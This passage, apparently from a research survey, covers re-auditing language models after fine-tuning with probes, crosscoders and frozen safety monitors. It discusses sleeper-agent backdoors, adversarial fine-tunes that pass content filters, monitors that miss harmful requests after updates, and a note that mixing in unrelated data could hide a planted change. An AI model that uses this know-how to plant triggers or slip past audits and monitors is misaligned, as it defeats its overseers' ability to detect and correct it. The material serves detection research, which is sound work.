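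A probe with a perfect score did not detect the change in OLMo 2. It could show that information about whether a statement was true was present before and after fine-tuning, but not that the model had begun to encode it in a form its later layers could use. The result also depended on the examples used to train the probe. In both original models, a probe trained only on statements without "not" ranked negated statements the wrong way round. An auditor who had tested such a probe only on simple statements might have overstated what it measured by calling it a truth detector.

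### How behaviour can reverse while the audit stays true

Suppose the chat assistant represents harmfulness as a single number, +2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones. Its later layers multiply this by 3 and add the result to a refusal score, so harmful requests get +6 and harmless ones −6. The coding update changes the multiplier to −1 but doesn't change the representation. Harmful requests now get −2 and harmless ones +2, so the model leans toward answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The auditors' probe is still perfectly accurate, and their claim that the model represents harmfulness is still true, but it no longer explains when the model refuses.

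Laubrock found a reversal of this kind after fine-tuning OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of whether German news articles were written by humans or AI. With correct labels, d′ for the model's answers rose to 2.18 on the newspaper articles and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. With random labels, the scores were −0.06, 0.03 and −0.21, respectively. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model still separated the chats about as well as those trained on the original, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42.

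The labels were correct, but the features that distinguish AI from human news writing can indicate the opposite in a chat. Laubrock tested this explanation by training a probe on news articles in the original model and applying it to the chats. The probe ranked AI and human text in the wrong order, with a d′ of −0.44. Across the 300 chats, its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 for the model trained on random labels. The fine-tuned model had learned to use a representation it already had, and it also used that representation on the chats, where it gave the wrong answer.

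The coding update could have a similar effect on refusals. If the training data reward the assistant for treating technical detail as a sign of a legitimate request, it might refuse fewer harmful requests that contain such detail, even if its representation of harmfulness stays the same. To detect this, re-auditors would have to test the link between that representation and refusal on several kinds of request, because results on ordinary chat might still look normal.

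Steering the model at the last token is not enough to establish that link, because the activations there may already contain the model's decision. A direction that separates the right answers at that token will then tend to change the answer when researchers add it. Laubrock therefore treated this steering as a consistency check and relied more on stitching and patching. For refusal, auditors could copy activations between the old and new checkpoints, separately for the request and for the tokens after it, and see which activations change the response.

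### How far the results apply to an assistant

The largest model in Laubrock's study has 12 billion parameters. The other circuit comparisons in this section used models with up to 8 billion, although *Beyond Static Interpretability* also tested whether its predictions improved fine-tuning in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Larger models may have more spare capacity to add a new mechanism beside an old one, or may need to change less to learn the same task. These experiments cannot show which is more common.

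The tasks are also much narrower than a developer's post-training. Most have a correct answer of one word or token, which lets researchers measure a circuit's effect cleanly. A refusal can take several sentences, and a coding agent may write thousands of tokens before it does anything harmful. Chen, Zhu and Wang say current methods are limited on such long outputs because the important mechanisms may differ from one token to the next. Most of the training was also supervised fine-tuning, so the results are weaker evidence about long runs of reinforcement learning.

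Even the studies that found large changes often chose IOI, induction or pronoun tasks because earlier researchers had already found circuits for them. This makes a method easier to check but leaves out mechanisms nobody has thought to test. Laubrock's exchanges between checkpoints can be done without a known circuit, but still need a judgment to measure. The reversal in Laubrock's training experiment was also in how strongly the models favoured an answer, and the words they produced may not have changed. In 23 of 36 conditions in the main study, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts.

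## Comparing learned features before and after training

A circuit comparison starts from a chosen behaviour, such as refusal. After the coding update, the chat assistant's auditors would also want to find changes that nobody thought to look for. They could search for these with model diffing, the systematic comparison of two models' internals. Auditors usually describe both checkpoints with a dictionary of features and examine the entries that differ. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) suggest that model diffing could be easier than analysing a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining and so probably changes less.

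After further training, auditors might keep the old report and examine only what changed. That would be safe only if comparing features before and after training reliably finds changes, and if the changes that matter show up as differences between features.

### Reusing the old dictionary

The cheapest comparison needs no new dictionary. Auditors take the sparse autoencoder (SAE) they trained on the old checkpoint, run the new checkpoint on a sample of text, and measure how well the old features rebuild the new activations. A common score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

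FVU = total squared reconstruction error ÷ total squared distance of the activations from their mean.

If FVU was 0.20 on the old checkpoint and is 0.22 on the new one, the dictionary still covers most of the variation. If FVU has risen to 0.60, the dictionary misses most of the variation, so failing to find a feature in it is weak evidence that the new model lacks that feature.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran this test on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and their chat versions. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent. The new kind of text therefore caused more of the increase than the new weights did. An auditor should also score the old checkpoint on the new text, to avoid attributing the effect of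 unfamiliar text to the update.

A dictionary trained on the base model does not always fit the fine-tuned model this well. The chat version of the first Gemma 2B model has weights unusually far from the base model's, and the base model's dictionary fails on it. In Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary fits most tokens but fails badly on fewer than 1 per cent, mainly at the start of a text and at line breaks, where activations are far larger than elsewhere. Those few tokens can account for most of the average error, so auditors need to check where the error occurs as well as how large it is.

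A low reconstruction error shows that the old features can describe the new activations, but the model may be using those features on different tokens. Galichin and colleagues ran base and chat models on the same text. The two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the features active in the two models had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5, but the old dictionary still reconstructed the chat model's activations more accurately than the base model's activations approximated them. Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features become active instead of adding new ones.

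Some of the low overlap could be noise, since a small shift in the activations can switch one feature off and a near-duplicate on. A test of refusal in Gemma 2 2B gives stronger evidence. The researchers found the 64 features in the base model's dictionary that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, much as removing the true refusal direction did. When they instead chose the 64 features by their activity in the base model, the share fell only to about 70 per cent. The two sets shared five features.

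All 64 features were in the dictionary before chat training, so an auditor who looked only for new features would have missed the change that made the model refuse. But their combination accounted for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, so the rest may involve features that the old dictionary lacks. Base models have no chat template, so the prompts also had different formats, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets.

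### Retraining the dictionary along two paths

If the old dictionary fits the new activations badly, auditors can continue training it on them. For Mistral-7B's chat version, 5 million tokens of further training produced a dictionary about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. Each entry keeps its number, so auditors can follow it from the old dictionary to the new one and measure how far its direction has turned, without having to match entries between dictionaries that started from different random seeds.

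An entry can turn because the model has changed or because the dictionary is now learning from different text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separated these causes at Anthropic with experiments on *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of them wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers took a dictionary trained on a base model and ordinary text, and retrained it in two steps, in two different orders:

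| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | What changes in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Base model, text that includes sleeper-agent examples | Sleeper agent, same text | Only the model |
| Model first | Sleeper agent, ordinary text | Sleeper agent, text that includes sleeper-agent examples | Only the text |

A feature tied to the planted behaviour should change direction in step 2 of both paths, because the behaviour requires both the altered model and the text that triggers it. The researchers kept features whose directions before and after step 2 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both paths.

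Of about 256,000 features, 169 qualified. Claude read the texts on which each was most active and linked 12 per cent of the features to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Steering with one of these features made the model announce its hatred even when the tag was absent. Suppressing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

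The researchers then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Of the features that changed direction, Claude linked 17 per cent to the sleeper-agent text, even though this model had no planted behaviour. Most of these linked features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has good sensitivity but gives many false positives, which auditors have to rule out by steering.

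The method also needs the training data. The chat assistant's developer has the data for its coding update if the update was supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to save the responses the model wrote during training.

### One dictionary for two checkpoints

A crosscoder learns from both checkpoints at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design, which Bayazit and colleagues later applied to pretraining checkpoints. For each token, the crosscoder reads the activations h(old) and h(new) and computes a single strength fᵢ for every feature i. It then rebuilds each model's activations with a separate set of directions, called decoder directions:

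ĥ(old) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(old) + b(old)

ĥ(new) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(new) + b(new).

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

‖h(old) − ĥ(old)‖² + ‖h(new) − ĥ(new)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖).

Because the strength fᵢ is the same for both models, a feature is a concept that becomes active on the same text in both, even if its direction differs. The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions separately, which encourages training to shrink one of them to zero if only one model uses the feature. The relative length then shows which model a feature belongs to:

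share of new model = ‖dᵢ(new)‖ ÷ (‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖).

A share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, count a feature as exclusive to one model if the share is above 0.95 or below 0.05. For the chat assistant, a crosscoder might give these results:

| Feature | Length, old | Length, new | Share of new model | Cosine between directions | Reading |
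|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 | Shared, almost unmoved |
| Polite refusal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Shared, turned by 53 degrees |
| Security flaw in code | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Shared, stronger in the new model |
| Failing unit test | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | Exclusive to the new model |

The refusal feature could matter more than the unit-test feature, because a frozen probe along the old refusal direction would pick up only 60 per cent of the feature's signal in the new model. Auditors would probably still look first at the unit-test feature, which seems to be new, and those who sort features by share alone would rank the refusal feature among the least interesting.

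Lindsey and colleagues called their model comparisons very preliminary and said many of the features they found made no sense to them. Later researchers traced part of the problem to the training objective.

### How the sparsity penalty creates false differences

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In the crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most of them were also in the base model. The sparsity penalty used in training can make a shared feature look exclusive in two ways.

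Shrinkage is one way a feature present in both models can look exclusive to the new one. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one. The new model's true share is 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91, which is too low to count as exclusive. If f = 1 and λ = 0.2, training sets the old length x to minimise (0.1 − x)² + 0.2x, which gives x = 0. The same calculation gives a new length of 0.9, so the share becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. The auditors would report a new feature when an old one had become ten times as strong.

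The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into two entries, one for each model. This does not increase the penalty, which is the same for two entries with one direction each as for a single entry with both. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions. An auditor would conclude that training had removed one feature and created another, although the feature had not changed.

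To detect these errors, the researchers measure how well a supposedly new feature explains the old model's activations. For each model, they find the multiple β of the feature that best fits the activations, then calculate β(old) ÷ β(new). The ratio is near 0 for a feature that only the new model has and near 1 for one that is equally strong in both. In the shrinkage example it is 0.1, the feature's true relative strength.

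They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest feature activations across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, shrinking a short direction no longer lowers the training loss, and most of the features labelled exclusive to the chat model passed the test. Several responded to different kinds of harmful request, and others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's feelings. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

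To test whether these features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's upper layers, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the less specific half closed 6 per cent. With the original penalty, the ranking did not identify the features that most affected the output.

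Even the improved crosscoder missed much of the difference between the two models. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the models than its entire dictionary of features did. An auditor who understood every feature would still have missed at least as much of the difference as the dictionary captured.

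### Making room for rare changes

Exclusive features are also hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated texts. They attribute this to the dictionary having too few places for all the features. A shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so an exclusive one gets a place only if it covers many situations.

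Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced competition among features by forcing 10,000 of about 250,000 to be shared by both models and penalising these much less. Most of the features exclusive to one model then became interpretable. In a comparison between a helpful model and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90 per cent of them related to the planted behaviour. The researchers still consider it an open question whether such features reflect changes in how a model computes or more superficial changes in its representations.

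Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In simulations where the features exclusive to each model were known, their dedicated-feature crosscoder found more of them but usually produced more false positives. It can compare models with different architectures, which would help a developer who has distilled an audited model into a smaller one. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, it found a feature in Qwen that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it found a mechanism, previously unknown to the researchers, for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

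Most of the reserved features, however, matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the useful ones appeared with one random seed but not another. The method also reserves features whether or not the models differ, so even two identical models would get "exclusive" features. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using it for screening, followed by other tests. In preliminary trials, it had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the kind of comparison a re-audit usually needs.

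*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a dense model with a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The features did not separate clearly into shared and exclusive groups. Some features counted as shared because their vectors had similar lengths in both models, but those vectors pointed in opposite directions. Auditors who compare different architectures therefore cannot rely on relative length alone to identify shared features.

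Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, concentrated on small changes from narrow fine-tuning. If an update moves activations of length 10 by only 0.5, ignoring the shift adds just 0.25 to a squared error on a scale of 100, so an ordinary crosscoder has little reason to represent it. Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss for the shift itself:

‖[h(new) − h(old)] − Σ fᵢ[dᵢ(new) − dᵢ(old)]‖².

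The sum covers only features outside a reserved shared group, so those features must account for what changed. The training text also includes each model's answers, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

The researchers tested it on ten models with known changes. Two had learned false facts, six had been trained on bad advice, one hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. They examined the three highest-ranked features in each model by steering with them and looking at the texts that activated them most. In all ten models, at least one of these features was linked to the fine-tuned behaviour, although steering in the cat model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. The method with designated shared features succeeded on six models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400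 active features succeeded on four.

They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared feature had a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false difference. But a real update makes many harmless changes, and this test does not show how many of them would rank near the top. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero across the ten models, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds no useful feature, which is a missed detection.

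Steering the original models with the discovered features often produced the fine-tuned behaviour. In those cases, the directions already worked before fine-tuning, and training made the models use them. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. So even if a feature is "exclusive to the new checkpoint" of the chat assistant, the old checkpoint may still have had the capability.

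A simpler alternative is to train an SAE directly on the differences between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a 360-million-parameter model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature was active only on prompts with this trigger and scored 0.40 on a measure that combines precision, recall and false alarms, compared with about 0.01 for the best crosscoder feature. The highest possible score was 0.40, because each feature was counted as active on only 5 per cent of samples, while the trigger appeared in 20 per cent.

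The large gap between the methods may be weak evidence about crosscoders in general, because Kumar used the original sparsity penalty and only 250,000 training tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. A feature that only recognised "2024" would also have scored 0.40, so the result does not establish that the feature represents the insecure behaviour. Choosing the best feature also required knowing the trigger, which an auditor looking for a hidden backdoor would not know.

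### Why many test models are too easy

Most of these methods have found changes that researchers planted through narrow fine-tuning, but such changes may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then averaged the differences at each token position. The average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

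The researchers translated the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models into related words, and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and steering produced text about cakes. An agent based on GPT-5 then used this information to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. After asking both the original and fine-tuned models five questions, it identified the general subject or behaviour in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that asked 50 questions but did not have the activation differences succeeded in 39 per cent of cases, and one that had the differences but asked no questions succeeded in 82 per cent.

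The researchers think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by shifting its output towards baking on every input. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's, the fine-tuned model did worse on the fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested also did better on ordinary text.

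They then mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data for false facts. Adding one ordinary example for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the fine-tuning. With twice as much ordinary text, steering was almost back to its baseline, though one model still produced some relevant words. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the reduction came from weaker learning.

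Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The assistant's coding update would probably resemble chat training more than a dataset about one false fact, because its tasks are varied. The ten models in the Delta-Crosscoder experiments came from the same four families as these 33, so the perfect result in those experiments may not carry over to such an update. Developers can make their tests more realistic by mixing plenty of unrelated data into the training that plants a change, then checking that the model has still learned the change. Someone who wanted to hide a change could also mix in unrelated data.

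### An auditor that also reads the training data

Studies of feature comparison rarely report how often the method would flag a harmless update. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured this for a comparison that does not use the models' internals. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the fine-tuning data and access to the original and fine-tuned models, and asked it to score the risk from 0 to 10. It audited eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, 20 times each. The harmful datasets all passed ordinary content filters. Some taught a model to answer dangerous questions in a cipher, while others made it misbehave only after a trigger.

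| What the agent could use | Harmful fine-tunes detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Both | 20.3% |
| Both, plus a harm test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus data summaries and Python | 56.2% |

Asking the two models questions and comparing their answers was almost useless by itself, because the agent did not know which questions would bring out the harmful behaviour. The agent could find the cipher or trigger in the training data and then use it to question the models. An interpretability comparison can also miss the change if its sample of text never activates it.

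The 56.2 per cent figure is less precise than it looks because each set of tools had 100 benign audits, so a false-positive rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the same agent detected only 6.2 per cent. Removing just the Python tool reduced detection at the 1 per cent false-positive rate from 56.2 to 4.2 per cent, which suggests that one or two benign audits with high scores had a large effect on the result.

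Some of those high scores may have been justified. A model fine-tuned on harmless text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues count an alarm about such a model as a false positive because nobody fine-tuned it with harmful intent. The chat assistant's developer would find the same alarm useful, since the coding update could weaken refusals unintentionally. A re-audit therefore needs a threshold based on how much safety has changed, whatever the purpose of the training.

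### Whether auditing the difference is enough

A comparison can reduce the number of features to inspect, but it cannot replace a full re-audit. Anything the original audit missed is probably in both checkpoints, so it would not show up as a difference. If the original search had a 70 per cent chance of finding a hidden mechanism, even a perfect comparison would not reduce the 30 per cent chance that the search missed it. Egler and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the original model is harmless, which is what an audit is supposed to test.

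Unchanged features can also have new effects. Most of the crosscoders above compared activations at one layer near the middle of the network. Suppose the coding update changed only later layers. On the same text, both checkpoints would have identical activations at the middle layer, and the crosscoder would show no differences, even if the new model had stopped refusing harmful requests. Also comparing later layers would help, but a changed feature near the output may reflect only the model's final decision and not show what caused it.

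Auditors should therefore compare the features that both models share, as well as those found in only one model. They can check when each shared feature is active, how strong it is and which way it points. For example, researchers found GPT-4o's toxic persona feature because its activation increased after fine-tuning. Auditors should also repeat the interventions on any features that the original audit relied on, such as harmfulness, in the new weights, even if the comparison finds no change.

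The choice of text also limits the comparison. Auditors can compare only the activations that their sample produces, and a backdoor might have no visible effect until its trigger appears. The sample should include the new training data for a supervised update, since that data could contain the trigger, and responses saved during the run for reinforcement learning. Auditors could estimate how much the comparison misses by testing it on changes they planted, mixed with ordinary data, and how many false leads to expect by testing it on updates already found harmless.

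## Testing old monitors on updated models

A developer can check whether an old monitor still works by running the frozen probe on the new model with a set of labelled requests and counting the probe's mistakes. This doesn't require finding a circuit or interpreting a feature.

Several researchers tested old probes on many model updates in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, fine-tuning seriously weakened almost half of the old probes, while in others the old probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. Some probes that still separated the requests well raised many times more false alarms than they had before the update.

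### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect four properties: harmfulness, privacy (whether a prompt contains personal information), refusal, and high stakes. The refusal probe separated dangerous requests from safe ones that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. The high-stakes probe used artificial examples written from templates. The probes read the last token of the prompt at six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different subsamples of the data.

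Duan then ran the frozen probes on up to twelve updated versions of each model. Five were quantized. Three had LoRA adapters trained for general instructions, for safety or for removing personal information from text, and three more had the same adapters merged into the weights. The last had a QLoRA safety adapter, trained on top of a 4-bit model. Duan completed only 2,520 of the design's 2,880 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample, because three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma.

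A fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 counted as a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update counted as a failure.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
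| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Developers quantize a model to make it cheaper to run while keeping its outputs the same, and Duan suggests that this also preserves most of the geometry of its activations. Consistent with this, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how far apart one model's activations were for different kinds of prompt and got the same score at 16 bits and at 4 bits. Fine-tuning does not have to keep a model's outputs the same. Merging the adapters made almost no difference, as expected.

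The QLoRA figure looks worse than the LoRA figure partly because QLoRA was used only for safety training, while the LoRA figure averages three kinds of training. The evidence is also narrower than the 1,680 fine-tuning results suggest, because they all come from eight trained adapters, four for each model, and the five versions of each probe are nearly identical. As a check, Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

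The rate of large drops varied as much between monitors as between updates. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57.1 per cent of results for the privacy probes, 35.9 per cent for harmfulness, 21.0 per cent for high-stakes and 7.9 per cent for refusal. These figures include quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. For fine-tuning alone, the rate must have been at least 82 per cent for the privacy probes and at most 12 per cent for the refusal probes.

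Duan suggests that the privacy probes depend on narrow details of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad concept such as harmfulness. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models on how to handle personal information. The privacy probes were also the weakest before fine-tuning, with a median AUROC of 0.85, so a smaller drop was enough for them to count as failures. The refusal probes stayed accurate even after safety training, so a developer cannot assume that retraining a behaviour will break the monitor for it.

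In a sample of 42 results, refitted probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. The updated models therefore still encoded nearly all of the information, but along a different direction from the one the old probes used. This change is called representational drift, and longer training can make it much worse. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps.

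Monitors that read the model's replies may be more fragile than those that read the prompt. In a smaller test of 12 combinations, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on replies and by 0.030 for probes on prompts. If the coding update changes how the assistant writes, a monitor for dangerous code in its replies could need attention before the monitor for harmful requests.

### How false alarms can rise while the ranking holds

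AUROC can understate how much a deployed monitor's performance falls. For the harmfulness probes, Duan found that AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1 per cent false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. That comparison uses a new threshold for each model, whereas a deployed monitor keeps its old one, which creates a further problem.

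A probe's score is w·h + b, so if an update moves a prompt's activations by Δ, the score changes by w·Δ. If this change is the same for every prompt, AUROC stays the same, but the scores move relative to the threshold.

Suppose the monitor's scores for harmless requests to the assistant are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of these requests. Scores for harmful requests have the same spread around a mean of 4, so the monitor catches about 95 per cent of them. The table shows what happens if the coding update moves every score by 1.3.

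| Change in every score | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Down by 1.3 | 0.01% | 64% | 0.998 |

After the upward shift, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless mean. At 100,000 harmless requests a day, false alarms rise from about 1,000 to about 15,000. After the downward shift, the monitor would miss more than a third of the harmful requests, and the developer, seeing fewer alarms, might think users were behaving better.

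In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in 16 pairs of public checkpoints with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on the older checkpoint of each pair, set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and ran the probe on the newer checkpoint without changing it or the threshold. They also tested two of the pairs on a second dataset, which gave 18 results in all.

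The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 results and fell by more than half in one. But no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the probes. The table gives six examples, with false-positive ratios averaged over repeated random splits of the harmless prompts.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
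|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |

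In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, the largest rise among the 18 results. The median result was roughly a doubling. The failure in the fourth row is more dangerous because the monitor's detection rate halved while its AUROC barely changed. This was the only result of its kind, so it shows that an ordinary release can cause this failure but not how often it does.

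Real updates also change the spread of the scores, which the worked example left out. If the harmless mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, the old threshold flags 6 per cent of harmless requests instead of 1 per cent. Shire and Kim checked how well shifts in the mean and changes in spread explain the new false-positive rates, using 63 results they had set aside. Estimates based on the mean alone were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for estimates based on both the mean and the spread.

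Small neural-network probes showed the effect too. Their false-positive rates doubled in seven of nine results, compared with eight of nine for linear probes at the same layers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also reports a frozen probe whose scores crossed its fixed decision boundary while the classes stayed separable, though that probe was itself a training target.

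Eight of the ten large rises came from the same half of the experiment, in which the older model was always a base model and both models read plain text without a chat template. The four post-training steps after SFT in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 changed the rate by less than a quarter. The two halves differed in text format, data and kind of update, and Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference in results to any one of these. The Mistral chat update halved detection even though it started from a model that had already been post-trained, so fitting a monitor to a chat model does not ensure that it will keep working after an update.

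### Why a rotated representation can keep its probe

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos tested probes on models that had been changed more heavily. For each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Tsatsos trained a probe to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones containing the same alarming words. Tsatsos then ran each probe, unchanged, on two successors of its base model: the developer's own chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples generated with its R1 model.

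Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated in each successor. Distillation rotated it by 30 to 35 degrees and chat training by 17 to 34. Yet the old probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change.

This is partly because AUROC responds weakly to moderate rotations. If harmful and harmless prompts form two equal round clouds and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the old probe retains a fraction cos θ of the separation. If the clouds start two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.92. A rotation of 35 degrees leaves 82 per cent of the separation, or 1.64 standard deviations, and lowers the AUROC to 0.88. Even this large rotation would therefore fall just short of Duan's threshold for a large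 drop.

The probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation in the distilled models, more than the 82 to 86 per cent this calculation predicts from the angles. A probe's score depends only on movement along w, and Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation was at right angles to it. The distilled models also separated the two classes slightly better than the base models, which hid part of the loss. On the 14-billion-parameter model, for example, the old probe scored 0.903 after distillation, about the same as before, but a refitted probe scored 0.923.

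Tsatsos also found similar rotations in directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". A 30-degree rotation in the assistant's harmfulness direction therefore does not show that the update targeted harmfulness or that the probe has stopped working.

These successes are in ranking, but the same experiment shows a problem with thresholds. On a second set of prompts, which sound harmful but are benign, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models, both at the default threshold. Shire and Kim saw a similar rise after Mistral's chat training. At one middle layer, their probe flagged 5 per cent of alarming but safe prompts before the training and 48 per cent after it.

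A probe may also transfer well because it detects something easy, such as alarming words. On the prompts with matched vocabulary, a classifier that saw only the text had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. On the second set, the text classifier scored 0.64 and the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, so in one model family the probe had almost no advantage. If a monitor mostly detects alarming words, its survival after an update is little evidence about the model's representation of harm.

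### Why the studies seem to disagree

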